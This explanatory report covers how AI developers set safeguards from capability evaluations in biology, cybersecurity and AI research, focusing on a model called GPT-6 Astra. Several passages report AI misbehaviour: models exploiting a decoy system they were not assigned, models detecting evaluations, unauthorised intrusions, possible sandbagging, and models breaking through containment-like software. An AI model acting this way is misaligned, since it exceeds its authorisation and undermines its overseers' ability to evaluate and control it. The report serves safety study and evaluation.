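# How AI developers set safeguard levels from capability evaluations across several risk domains

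## Risk domains, capability tests and safeguards

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The results help the companies decide which protections a model needs. Since 2023, several developers have published the rules they follow, in documents usually called safety frameworks. These rules treat each danger separately, so a model may need stronger protections against one danger than another.

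For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model, released on 3 September 2026, in three domains. In cybersecurity, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the higher of the company's two thresholds. In biology and chemistry, it reached High, the lower threshold. In AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, it stayed below High. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the Critical rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without a person directing the individual steps.

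OpenAI could apply the strictest safeguards to everything Astra does, since a single model has all the abilities. It could match the safeguards to each domain, so that questions about cell cultures and questions about browser flaws are subject to different restrictions. Or it could base the safeguards on how dangerous the release would be as a whole, rather than on the individual ratings. Developers have used versions of all three approaches.

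### Basic terms

A risk domain is an area of possible severe harm that a developer assesses separately, such as biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a domain only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not achievable in the same way with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Nuclear weapons do not currently qualify. OpenAI keeps them in a separate research category, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings.

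A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a domain. For one of its biology tests, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write up 52 laboratory procedures they had used. For each procedure, they wrote three questions that introduce a realistic mistake and describe the failed result. The model has to find the mistake and correct it. The test doesn't involve making a weapon, but OpenAI uses it because it believes hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a would-be attacker.

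A capability threshold describes an ability that worries the developer. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what novices could have done with the tools of 2021, and the difference is called uplift. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the whole process of making a regulated or new threat without human intervention.

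Scores on laboratory questions cannot establish whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so the developer's rating is a judgement. For each automated test, OpenAI chooses an indicative threshold, a score that counts as evidence that the model may have the ability in question. Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds for High in biology. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, adding that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

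Safeguards are the protections a developer applies based on the results of its capability tests. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its conversations, banning accounts and guarding the model against theft. The developer publishes its tests, ratings and safeguards in a system card released alongside the model. The card may omit some information. For example, OpenAI's card for Astra summarizes an internal safeguards report but leaves out the details that could help an attacker.

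Harm can come from misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person uses the model maliciously, for example to write a self-spreading attack on widely used software. In misalignment, the model takes a harmful action that nobody authorised, such as breaking into another organisation's server while working on an innocent task. OpenAI planned Astra's cybersecurity safeguards around both. Checking a customer's identity may stop a criminal from getting access, but it does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer.

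### Capability, propensity and risk

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses could fail an ordinary virology test even if it knew the answers, so OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses (which developers call a helpful-only model), with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get better performance from the model.

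Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is capable of doing. OpenAI ran an experiment on Astra and several other models that shows the difference. The company gave the models difficult hacking problems and left a decoy storage system, which was not the assigned target, within reach. It set reasoning effort to the maximum and turned off its products' usual cybersecurity safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to exploit the decoy in 59.6% of cases, while Astra never did. Astra was still capable of it, since at least some of its attacks succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to attack the decoy in a study of monitoring.

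Such a result is less reassuring if the model behaves differently outside the test. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. In a simulation of the company's internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of runs.

A model's propensities matter more for misalignment than for misuse. A malicious user supplies the harmful intention and will work to overcome any reluctance in the model, whereas an unauthorised action starts with the model's own tendencies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reflects this difference. It lets the company accept the risk of a model that has reached the lowest misalignment threshold if the company judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that significant harm would require, but it provides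 no such exception for misuse.

Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm once safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind first assesses inherent risk, which is the risk a model would pose without protections, and then residual risk, which remains after protections are added. To assess residual risk, it considers how well the protections work, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse comparable models, and whether other companies already offer similar abilities with weaker protections. A model that poses little risk when only a few trusted testers can use it may therefore pose much more once it is open to the public. The risk can also change even if the model doesn't, for instance because a competitor releases something similar.

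### From test to release

The path from a test to a release has five steps, although developers do not all describe them in the same way:

1. Testing: the developer runs capability evaluations in each domain.
2. Rating: it weighs the results for one domain with other evidence and decides which threshold, if any, the model has reached.
3. Combination: it keeps the ratings for different domains apart, lets one of them govern the whole model, or draws them into an overall judgement.
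4. Safeguards: it selects protections and checks whether they work.
5. Release decision: its leaders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

At OpenAI, staff compile the automated test results into a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as trials in a real laboratory. If the model has crossed one, staff prepare a safeguards report. This report lists the protections against each way harm could occur, gives the evidence that they work and estimates the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

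The steps overlap in practice. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. When OpenAI realised that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity, it strengthened the protections around its own use of the model and paused internal work that did not comply with them, all before the release decision.

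### The frameworks and their domains

Three companies published the first frameworks within nine months. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, becoming the third frontier developer to adopt such a document, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. All three have since revised their rules heavily. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025, and the company said in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by late May. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 in April 2026.

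As the companies revised their rules, they also changed the domains they cover, sometimes in opposite directions. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and left it to ordinary usage policies. Five months later, Flynn, King and Dragan announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that Google DeepMind had added a domain for harmful manipulation. The table below lists the domains in the three companies' current approaches. Anthropic's entries follow *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the threats the company assessed for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it evaluated under the rewritten policy.

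| Area of harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological and chemical | Chemical and biological, with known and novel weapons assessed separately | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Hacking | Cybersecurity | Cyber risks | Cyber |
| AI research | AI self-improvement | Automated AI research and development | Machine learning research and development |
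| Misalignment | No separate tracked domain; a route to harm in the others | Misaligned models; autonomy | Assessed together with machine learning research |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | None listed | Harmful manipulation (exploratory) |

The companies agree on weapons, hacking and AI research as risk domains, but their treatment of misalignment is harder to compare. If a model broke into an outside system on its own initiative, OpenAI would classify this under cybersecurity, where its threat model for Astra includes unauthorised actions by the model. Google DeepMind puts its threshold for abilities that would let a model escape basic oversight in the same domain as machine learning research, separate from cyber misuse. A model with no misalignment rating may therefore have received much the same scrutiny in another domain.

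### Safeguards for one domain and for the whole model

A developer can confine some safeguards to a single domain. OpenAI scans conversations with Astra using fast classifiers, small programs that detect whether the subject is biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If a classifier flags a conversation, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a catalogue of threats in that field and blocks it if the risk is high. Users discussing other subjects should not notice these checks. OpenAI also runs separate trusted-access programmes for life-science organisations and security professionals. Each programme has its own entry conditions and gives vetted users fewer restrictions.

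Such a safeguard mostly inconveniences people who work in the domain. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%, which is a nuisance for biologists but doesn't affect programmers or translators.

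Developers cannot secure a model's weights separately for each risk domain. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and the same files hold everything it can do, from hacking to virology. Anyone who steals them can run the model on other machines, beyond the reach of the developer's classifiers and account bans, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses requests. Google DeepMind gives this removal of safeguards as its reason for protecting the weights of models that reach its misuse thresholds.

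Because a model has one set of weights to protect, the domain that calls for the strongest security tends to set the level for the others. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its critical thresholds, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For weapons, hacking and manipulation, it recommends level 2 with additions. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. If a model reached both the weapons threshold and the automation threshold, following the level 4 recommendation would give its knowledge of weapons far stronger protection than the weapons threshold alone calls for.

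Other safeguards start in one domain but also apply to others. With Astra's release, OpenAI introduced a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions while it uses tools and can pause a conversation if the model appears to be doing something the user did not ask for. The Critical rating in cybersecurity was a major reason for it, but the monitor looks for unauthorised data transfers and destructive changes in work on any subject, including an accountant's spreadsheet. Its coverage varies by product, and OpenAI does not run it on one of its older programming interfaces, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

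Astra fell short of a High rating in AI self-improvement, but reaching it would not have added any required safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in that domain requires only strong security. Astra's rating in biology and chemistry already required security to the same standard, and its cybersecurity rating led OpenAI to add encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model.

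## How test results become a rating in one domain

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6 Astra in biology and chemistry depends largely on four tests of laboratory knowledge, all in biology. OpenAI thinks biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, so it concentrates its testing there and uses the results to rate the whole category. It also considers red-teaming (attempts by testers to get harmful help out of the model), outside evaluations and earlier laboratory studies with human participants.

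### The four tests for High

Because the High threshold is about helping novices, the four tests focus on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. The questions cover procedures that have gone wrong and details that rarely appear in print.

The virology test consists of 322 questions from SecureBio. Each describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts for comparison, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at the experts' 78th-percentile score, which was 30.8% and which it rounds to 31%.

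ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. Each one adds a glaring error to a procedure and describes the outcome, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote the questions as multiple choice, and OpenAI removed the answer options to make the test harder and more realistic. Among 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, the 80th-percentile score was 54%.

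OpenAI built the tacit-knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy specialising in biological risks. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover every stage of creating a biological threat, and the answers should be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. The indicative threshold is 80%, the score the experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question were taken as the group's answer.

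TroubleshootingBench, the test based on scientists' own procedures, has 156 questions. The procedures are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Twelve experts took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
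| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On raw scores, Astra passed two of the four tests, virology and TroubleshootingBench. If refusals count as successes, it also passed the tacit-knowledge test. It did not pass ProtocolQA either way.

Whether a model passes a test depends as much on the pass mark as on its score. Astra's raw scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are only seven points apart, yet it failed one and passed the other, because the human experts did much better on the published procedures. The expert groups are also small. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the results of two or three of them, so a different group might have produced a noticeably different pass mark.

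All four tests compare the model with experts, but the High threshold concerns how much a model helps novices. OpenAI infers that a model that troubleshoots as well as a good specialist could stand in for the experienced colleague a novice lacks. None of the tests checks whether a novice could follow the model's advice.

### Refusals and hidden ability

Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal would normally earn no marks. On the tacit-knowledge test, refusals accounted for the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI identifies refusals and counts them all as correct, which gives an upper bound on what Astra would have scored if it had answered every question.

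Astra's true ability probably lies between the two scores. It gave 38 correct answers and needed 48 to reach 80%, so it would have had to know at least 10 of the 16 answers it refused to give. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) instead leaves refusals out of the calculation. By that method, Astra would score 38 out of 44 on the tacit-knowledge test, or about 86%, which is also a pass.

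Because refusals count as successes, training a model to refuse more can raise its adjusted score. A model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more than its predecessors on some of the High tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the apparent jump in scores to this rather than to greater ability in biology. SecureBio's results fit that explanation. Astra set a new high of 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, but it scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and six points lower on highly specialised biology.

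Testing a helpful-only model removes most of the guesswork about how much ability refusals are hiding. SecureBio had access to several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, and tested them on a task about evading the safety checks DNA suppliers run on orders. A variant with its trained refusals but no biology classifiers refused every request, while the helpful-only variant scored 69.8%. SecureBio cautions that its capability scores do not measure how much help a member of the public could get with the normal safeguards on.

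A helpful-only model sometimes scores lower than the ordinary version. On one of OpenAI's protein tests, the helpful-only version of Astra got 0.35, against 0.40 for the ordinary version. The different training may make a model somewhat less capable, and scores also vary between runs. OpenAI reported the better result as the headline figure.

### The four tests for Critical

In biology, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable experts to make new threats or can complete the whole process by itself. OpenAI believes the obstacles at this level include creative thinking and the design of new pathogens. It uses four tests of how well a model can predict the results of biological experiments, three of them based on unpublished data. None involves designing a pathogen, but OpenAI treats this predictive ability as a proxy for that more dangerous skill because good predictions could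 spare a researcher much trial and error.

| Test | What the model has to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral packaging | How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect its activity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry | How readily three bat coronaviruses enter cells with receptors from different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
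| Co-evolution | Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and bacterial DNA evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra passed none of the tests. It came close to the threshold only on viral packaging, where its score was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. It was also barely ahead of the earlier model on cell entry. The gain was clearer on protein function, where Sol had scored 0.30.

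The thresholds for these tests come mainly from expert opinion rather than the scores of people who took them. For the three new tests, OpenAI held several rounds of internal discussion and surveyed 14 outside experts. For the co-evolution test, it also calculated the score someone could get by assuming that the mutations seen in other samples would recur. The packaging threshold follows guidance from internal and external experts. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on this task. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and difficult to set, and expects to change them.

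In the protein test, the model receives measurements for about half the mutations in a thoroughly studied protein and has to predict the rest. This problem is more constrained than designing something new, so OpenAI believes that a low score may indicate limited Critical ability. That inference is reasonable, because a model that cannot solve the easier problem is unlikely to solve the harder one unaided. However, the model might still help an expert in ways that have little to do with predicting measurements.

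The four tests also cover the two routes to Critical unevenly. All of them concern design, and none measures whether a model could run laboratory equipment through the whole process of making a threat. OpenAI has begun to look at this for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms the model could carry out on its own.

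### Flawed and saturated tests

OpenAI retired two older tests for Critical in biology after publishing Astra's results on them. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that exactly one protein in each set would bind, but some unfinished versions of Astra inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software. The final version scored 0%, down from 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop probably doesn't reflect a loss of biological skill.

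In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences, and a second AI system estimated how well they would work. OpenAI concluded that it would become harder to tell whether a model was getting better at biology or learning the second system's errors. OpenAI's new tests compare predictions with laboratory measurements instead.

Other tests stop being useful because models become too good at them. Researchers call a test saturated when it can no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. This can happen at scores well below 100%, for instance if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key has errors. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be close, and it is considering retiring both. These are two of the three tests that Astra's High rating relies on. Without them, Astra would have one pass, in virology, and one failure, on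 ProtocolQA.

A model that passes a saturated test still has the ability the test measures, but the developer can't tell how much further that ability goes. This is a serious problem when there is a higher threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used to identify High models because recent models had saturated them. In AI self-improvement, it dropped one test that was becoming saturated and another in which some problems turned out to be impossible under the test conditions.

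Replacement tests are often introduced before anyone knows what score should cause concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used for each rating from "additional informational assessments". One exploratory test Turner describes measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 private results from seven academics, which keeps the answers out of the training data but leaves a very small sample.

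### The cybersecurity rating

Astra reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity on a different mix of evidence. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI used several benchmarks, and ExploitBench gave the most striking result. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into an attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, presents the benchmark as saturated.

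OpenAI warned in the system card that contamination, where a model has already seen relevant material in its training data, may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra received a description of a flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw, used that one and got full credit. Recalling published flaws is still useful to an attacker, but it reveals less about what the model could do with a flaw that nobody has written about.

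OpenAI responded by building a replacement test from 20 serious flaws in V8 that became public after Astra's training data ends, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported, which contamination cannot explain.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. In one, the model has to analyse software derived from 19 privately written programs without seeing the original code. Given four attempts at each problem, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol solved 68.7%. In the other, an internal test, the model tries to break through software similar to the components OpenAI uses to contain its own models. Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, and Sol broke through one.

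OpenAI had its own security experts test whether Astra could attack real, well-defended systems by itself, because high benchmark scores could not show this. The experts set up attempts on a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra received a goal, the source code, standard tools and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

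Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and kept the product names secret.

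Tests in which a model attacks real software come much closer to measuring the capability described in the threshold than the biology tests do. An expert can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works, with little risk to anyone. A responsible developer would not test a biology rating by having someone make a weapon, so it has to reason from questions, predictions and harmless laboratory tasks.

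### Does Astra defeat well-defended targets?

The security company Irregular reached a more limited conclusion about Astra's abilities in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports results on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the seven in the most difficult category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its usual defences in place.

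This is a poor match for a threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". In one of Irregular's examples, Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps malicious web content away from the rest of the computer. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get through the sandbox. However, Astra did get through it in OpenAI's browser assessment.

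Test conditions may explain part of the difference. Irregular tested without public internet access, whereas OpenAI provided web access and let dozens of copies of the model work together for many hours. A success is also stronger evidence than a failure, because it proves that the ability exists, while a failure may reflect too little time or poor tools. Irregular's finding is still a reason not to read "many" too broadly, since OpenAI's expert-led attempts covered only two products. Irregular itself concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems.

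Later evidence strengthens the case for Critical. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help and with their cybersecurity safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results are relevant to the part of the threshold about complete attacks from a broad goal, which the browser and operating-system attempts did not address directly.

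The exercise was easier than a real attack in some respects. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security staff on duty. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal resources that AISI had meant to block, although neither obtained login details that way. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 at a median of $168. The models are unlikely to have succeeded this consistently by luck, but the exercise does not show how often they would succeed against an organisation that was watching for them.

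### "Meets", "treated as" and "cannot rule out"

Developers word a rating according to how sure they are. When a developer says a model "meets" or "reaches" a threshold, it believes the model has the ability in question. When it is "treating" the model as High, it is applying the safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model has the ability. When it "cannot rule out" a threshold, it has enough evidence to take the possibility seriously, and testing continues.

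OpenAI adopted the precautionary wording for biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. OpenAI treated the product as High while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It took the same approach to GPT-5's reasoning model a few weeks later. OpenAI also used the wording for cybersecurity with the GPT-5.6 models.

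OpenAI's wording can blur the difference between finding that a model has reached a threshold and treating it that way as a precaution. In its overall findings on Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model "reaches" High in biology, but in the detailed discussion it wrote that it was treating Astra as High as a precaution. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary in which GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, even though its scores on the High biology tests had fallen slightly. The required safeguards are the same either way, but someone judging the danger would want to know whether OpenAI had found proof or was being careful.

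In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from the weakest of these findings to the strongest in less than four weeks. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on the previous few days' internal tests and expert views. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced that Astra did meet the threshold.

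OpenAI tightened its internal security at the time of the August announcement, without waiting for the second finding, and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and testing. The main advantage of acting on a weaker standard of proof is that protections start sooner. Confirming the rating took weeks, during which the model could have caused harm inside the company. The disadvantage is that a false alarm delays useful work, and OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Anthropic had accepted a similar risk of unnecessary precautions in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

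OpenAI was less cautious about Critical in biology. Because GPT-6.2 Astra passed none of the four tests, the company concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical, even though the thresholds were preliminary and the tests did not directly cover automated laboratory work. The decision is defensible given the low scores, particularly on cell entry and co-evolution, where Astra was far from the cut-off. But OpenAI judged only that the evidence for Critical was weak, which is a lower standard than ruling Critical out. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI development, doubts that Astra deserves a Critical rating but is not confident that it doesn't.

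Low scores would be weaker evidence still if a model were deliberately underperforming, which developers cannot fully exclude.

### From test scores to the laboratory

The biology rating depends on the assumption that a model that answers questions well will also give a novice practical help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this assumption in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The funders, which included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had no authority over the study's design.

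Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on standard laboratory tasks that together represent the main stages of producing a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. Those in the AI group could consult the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

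The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant, either on this measure or on any individual task, although the AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%).

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI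 hindered people, to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group.

So the trial makes a very large benefit from these models unlikely, but it is compatible with a moderate benefit or none. It bears directly on OpenAI's early precautionary ratings. GPT-5 became available to the AI group on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5's reasoning version as High. The internet group, which had no AI help, was also a fair stand-in for OpenAI's baseline, a novice with 2021 tools. The trial cannot help determine whether a 1.4-fold improvement would count as "meaningful" help.

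Several observations suggest why strong test results did not carry over. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. On a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

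OpenAI has acknowledged part of this problem. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced a test of 100 routine tasks using raw experimental data. OpenAI introduced the test because benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, where experiments fail and observations conflict. However, the new test still measures the model's own answers, not what a person can do with them.

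Developers can respond to disappointing results by saying that tests give only a lower bound on ability. This argument has some merit for the novice trial, because participants had received only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The models are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

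But even if a benchmark score is a lower bound on what a model can do, it may overstate how much the model helps a novice who lacks basic lab skills such as pipetting. The trial offers little support for the idea that novices just needed to use the models more, because participants who relied on them heavily were no more successful at growing cells than those who did not. Better prompting skills might have helped, but the trial was not designed to measure that.

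The result for 2025 models also cannot establish how much Astra would help. Measuring that would require a similar trial with a current model, and either many more participants or tasks that more of them could finish. When only around 6% of participants finish, 150 people are too few to distinguish an assistant that doesn't help from one that doubles a novice's chances.

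## One level for the whole model, set by its highest rating

A developer that has rated a model in several domains can reduce the ratings to one level for the whole model, most simply by using the highest rating. OpenAI scored its models this way under its first framework. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels worked similarly from 2023, though less strictly after 2024. OpenAI moved to separate safeguards for each domain in 2025, and Anthropic to an overall judgement of risk in 2026.

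### How the rule works

If r(d) is a model's rating in domain d, the model's level L is the maximum of r(d) over all the domains the developer assesses:

L = max r(d)

Suppose a developer uses the ratings Low, Medium, High and Critical, and assesses two models in four domains.

| Domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | High |
| Biological weapons | Low | High |
| Persuasion | Low | High |
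| Autonomy | Low | High |
| Overall level | High | High |

Model A is dangerous only as a hacking tool, while Model B is dangerous in every domain. Both are rated High overall, so if safeguards depend only on the overall level, they get the same safeguards.

Averaging the ratings would distinguish the two models but understate the danger of Model A. On a scale from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical, Model A would average 1.5 and Model B 3. Model A's average is halfway between Low and Medium, even though the model can do as much damage to computer networks as Model B. Using the highest rating prevents a developer from offsetting a severe danger in one domain with good results in the others.

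The rule assumes that ratings are comparable across domains, so that a High rating in persuasion is about as serious as a High rating in biology. The model's level also depends on which domains the developer tracks, since adding a domain can raise the level but never lower it.

### OpenAI's 2023 scorecard

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included self-replication and AI research. Each category had its own definitions of Low, Medium, High and Critical. The same rating could therefore refer to very different abilities in different categories, as the definitions of Medium and High show.

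| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster at key tasks | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan from start to finish |
| CBRN | Helps experts create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or helps people with basic training create a threat |
| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Is as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a country |
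| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks | Carries out open-ended machine learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement |

OpenAI planned to score each category twice, before and after mitigation, and the two scores would have different consequences. For the first score, it would test the most dangerous versions of the model it knew how to make, including versions trained for a particular kind of misuse. For the second, it would repeat the tests on a version with protections.

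| Highest score in any category | Consequence |
|---|---|
| High or Critical before mitigation | OpenAI must strengthen its security against theft |
| Critical before mitigation | OpenAI must also have dependable evidence that the model will not start tasks at that level of risk unless explicitly told to |
| High after mitigation | OpenAI cannot release the model but can keep developing it |
| Critical after mitigation | OpenAI can neither release the model nor develop it further, except to make it safer |

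If a model scored High for CBRN threats before mitigation and Medium afterwards, OpenAI could release it but would still need stronger security, because someone who stole the model could remove the mitigations.

OpenAI did not need an overall score to apply the release limit, because requiring the highest score to be Medium or below is the same as requiring every score to be. One High score was enough to prevent a release, and OpenAI could remove that barrier by improving its protections in that category alone, for instance by giving access only to trusted users. The company explained that abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate, so waiting for several scores to rise together would be less safe. It also hoped that separate categories would allow targeted protections and reduce the need for more disruptive measures.

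### How persuasion set GPT-4o's overall score

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows the rule in use. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and borderline Medium for persuasion. The overall score was therefore Medium, even though only persuasion was rated above Low.

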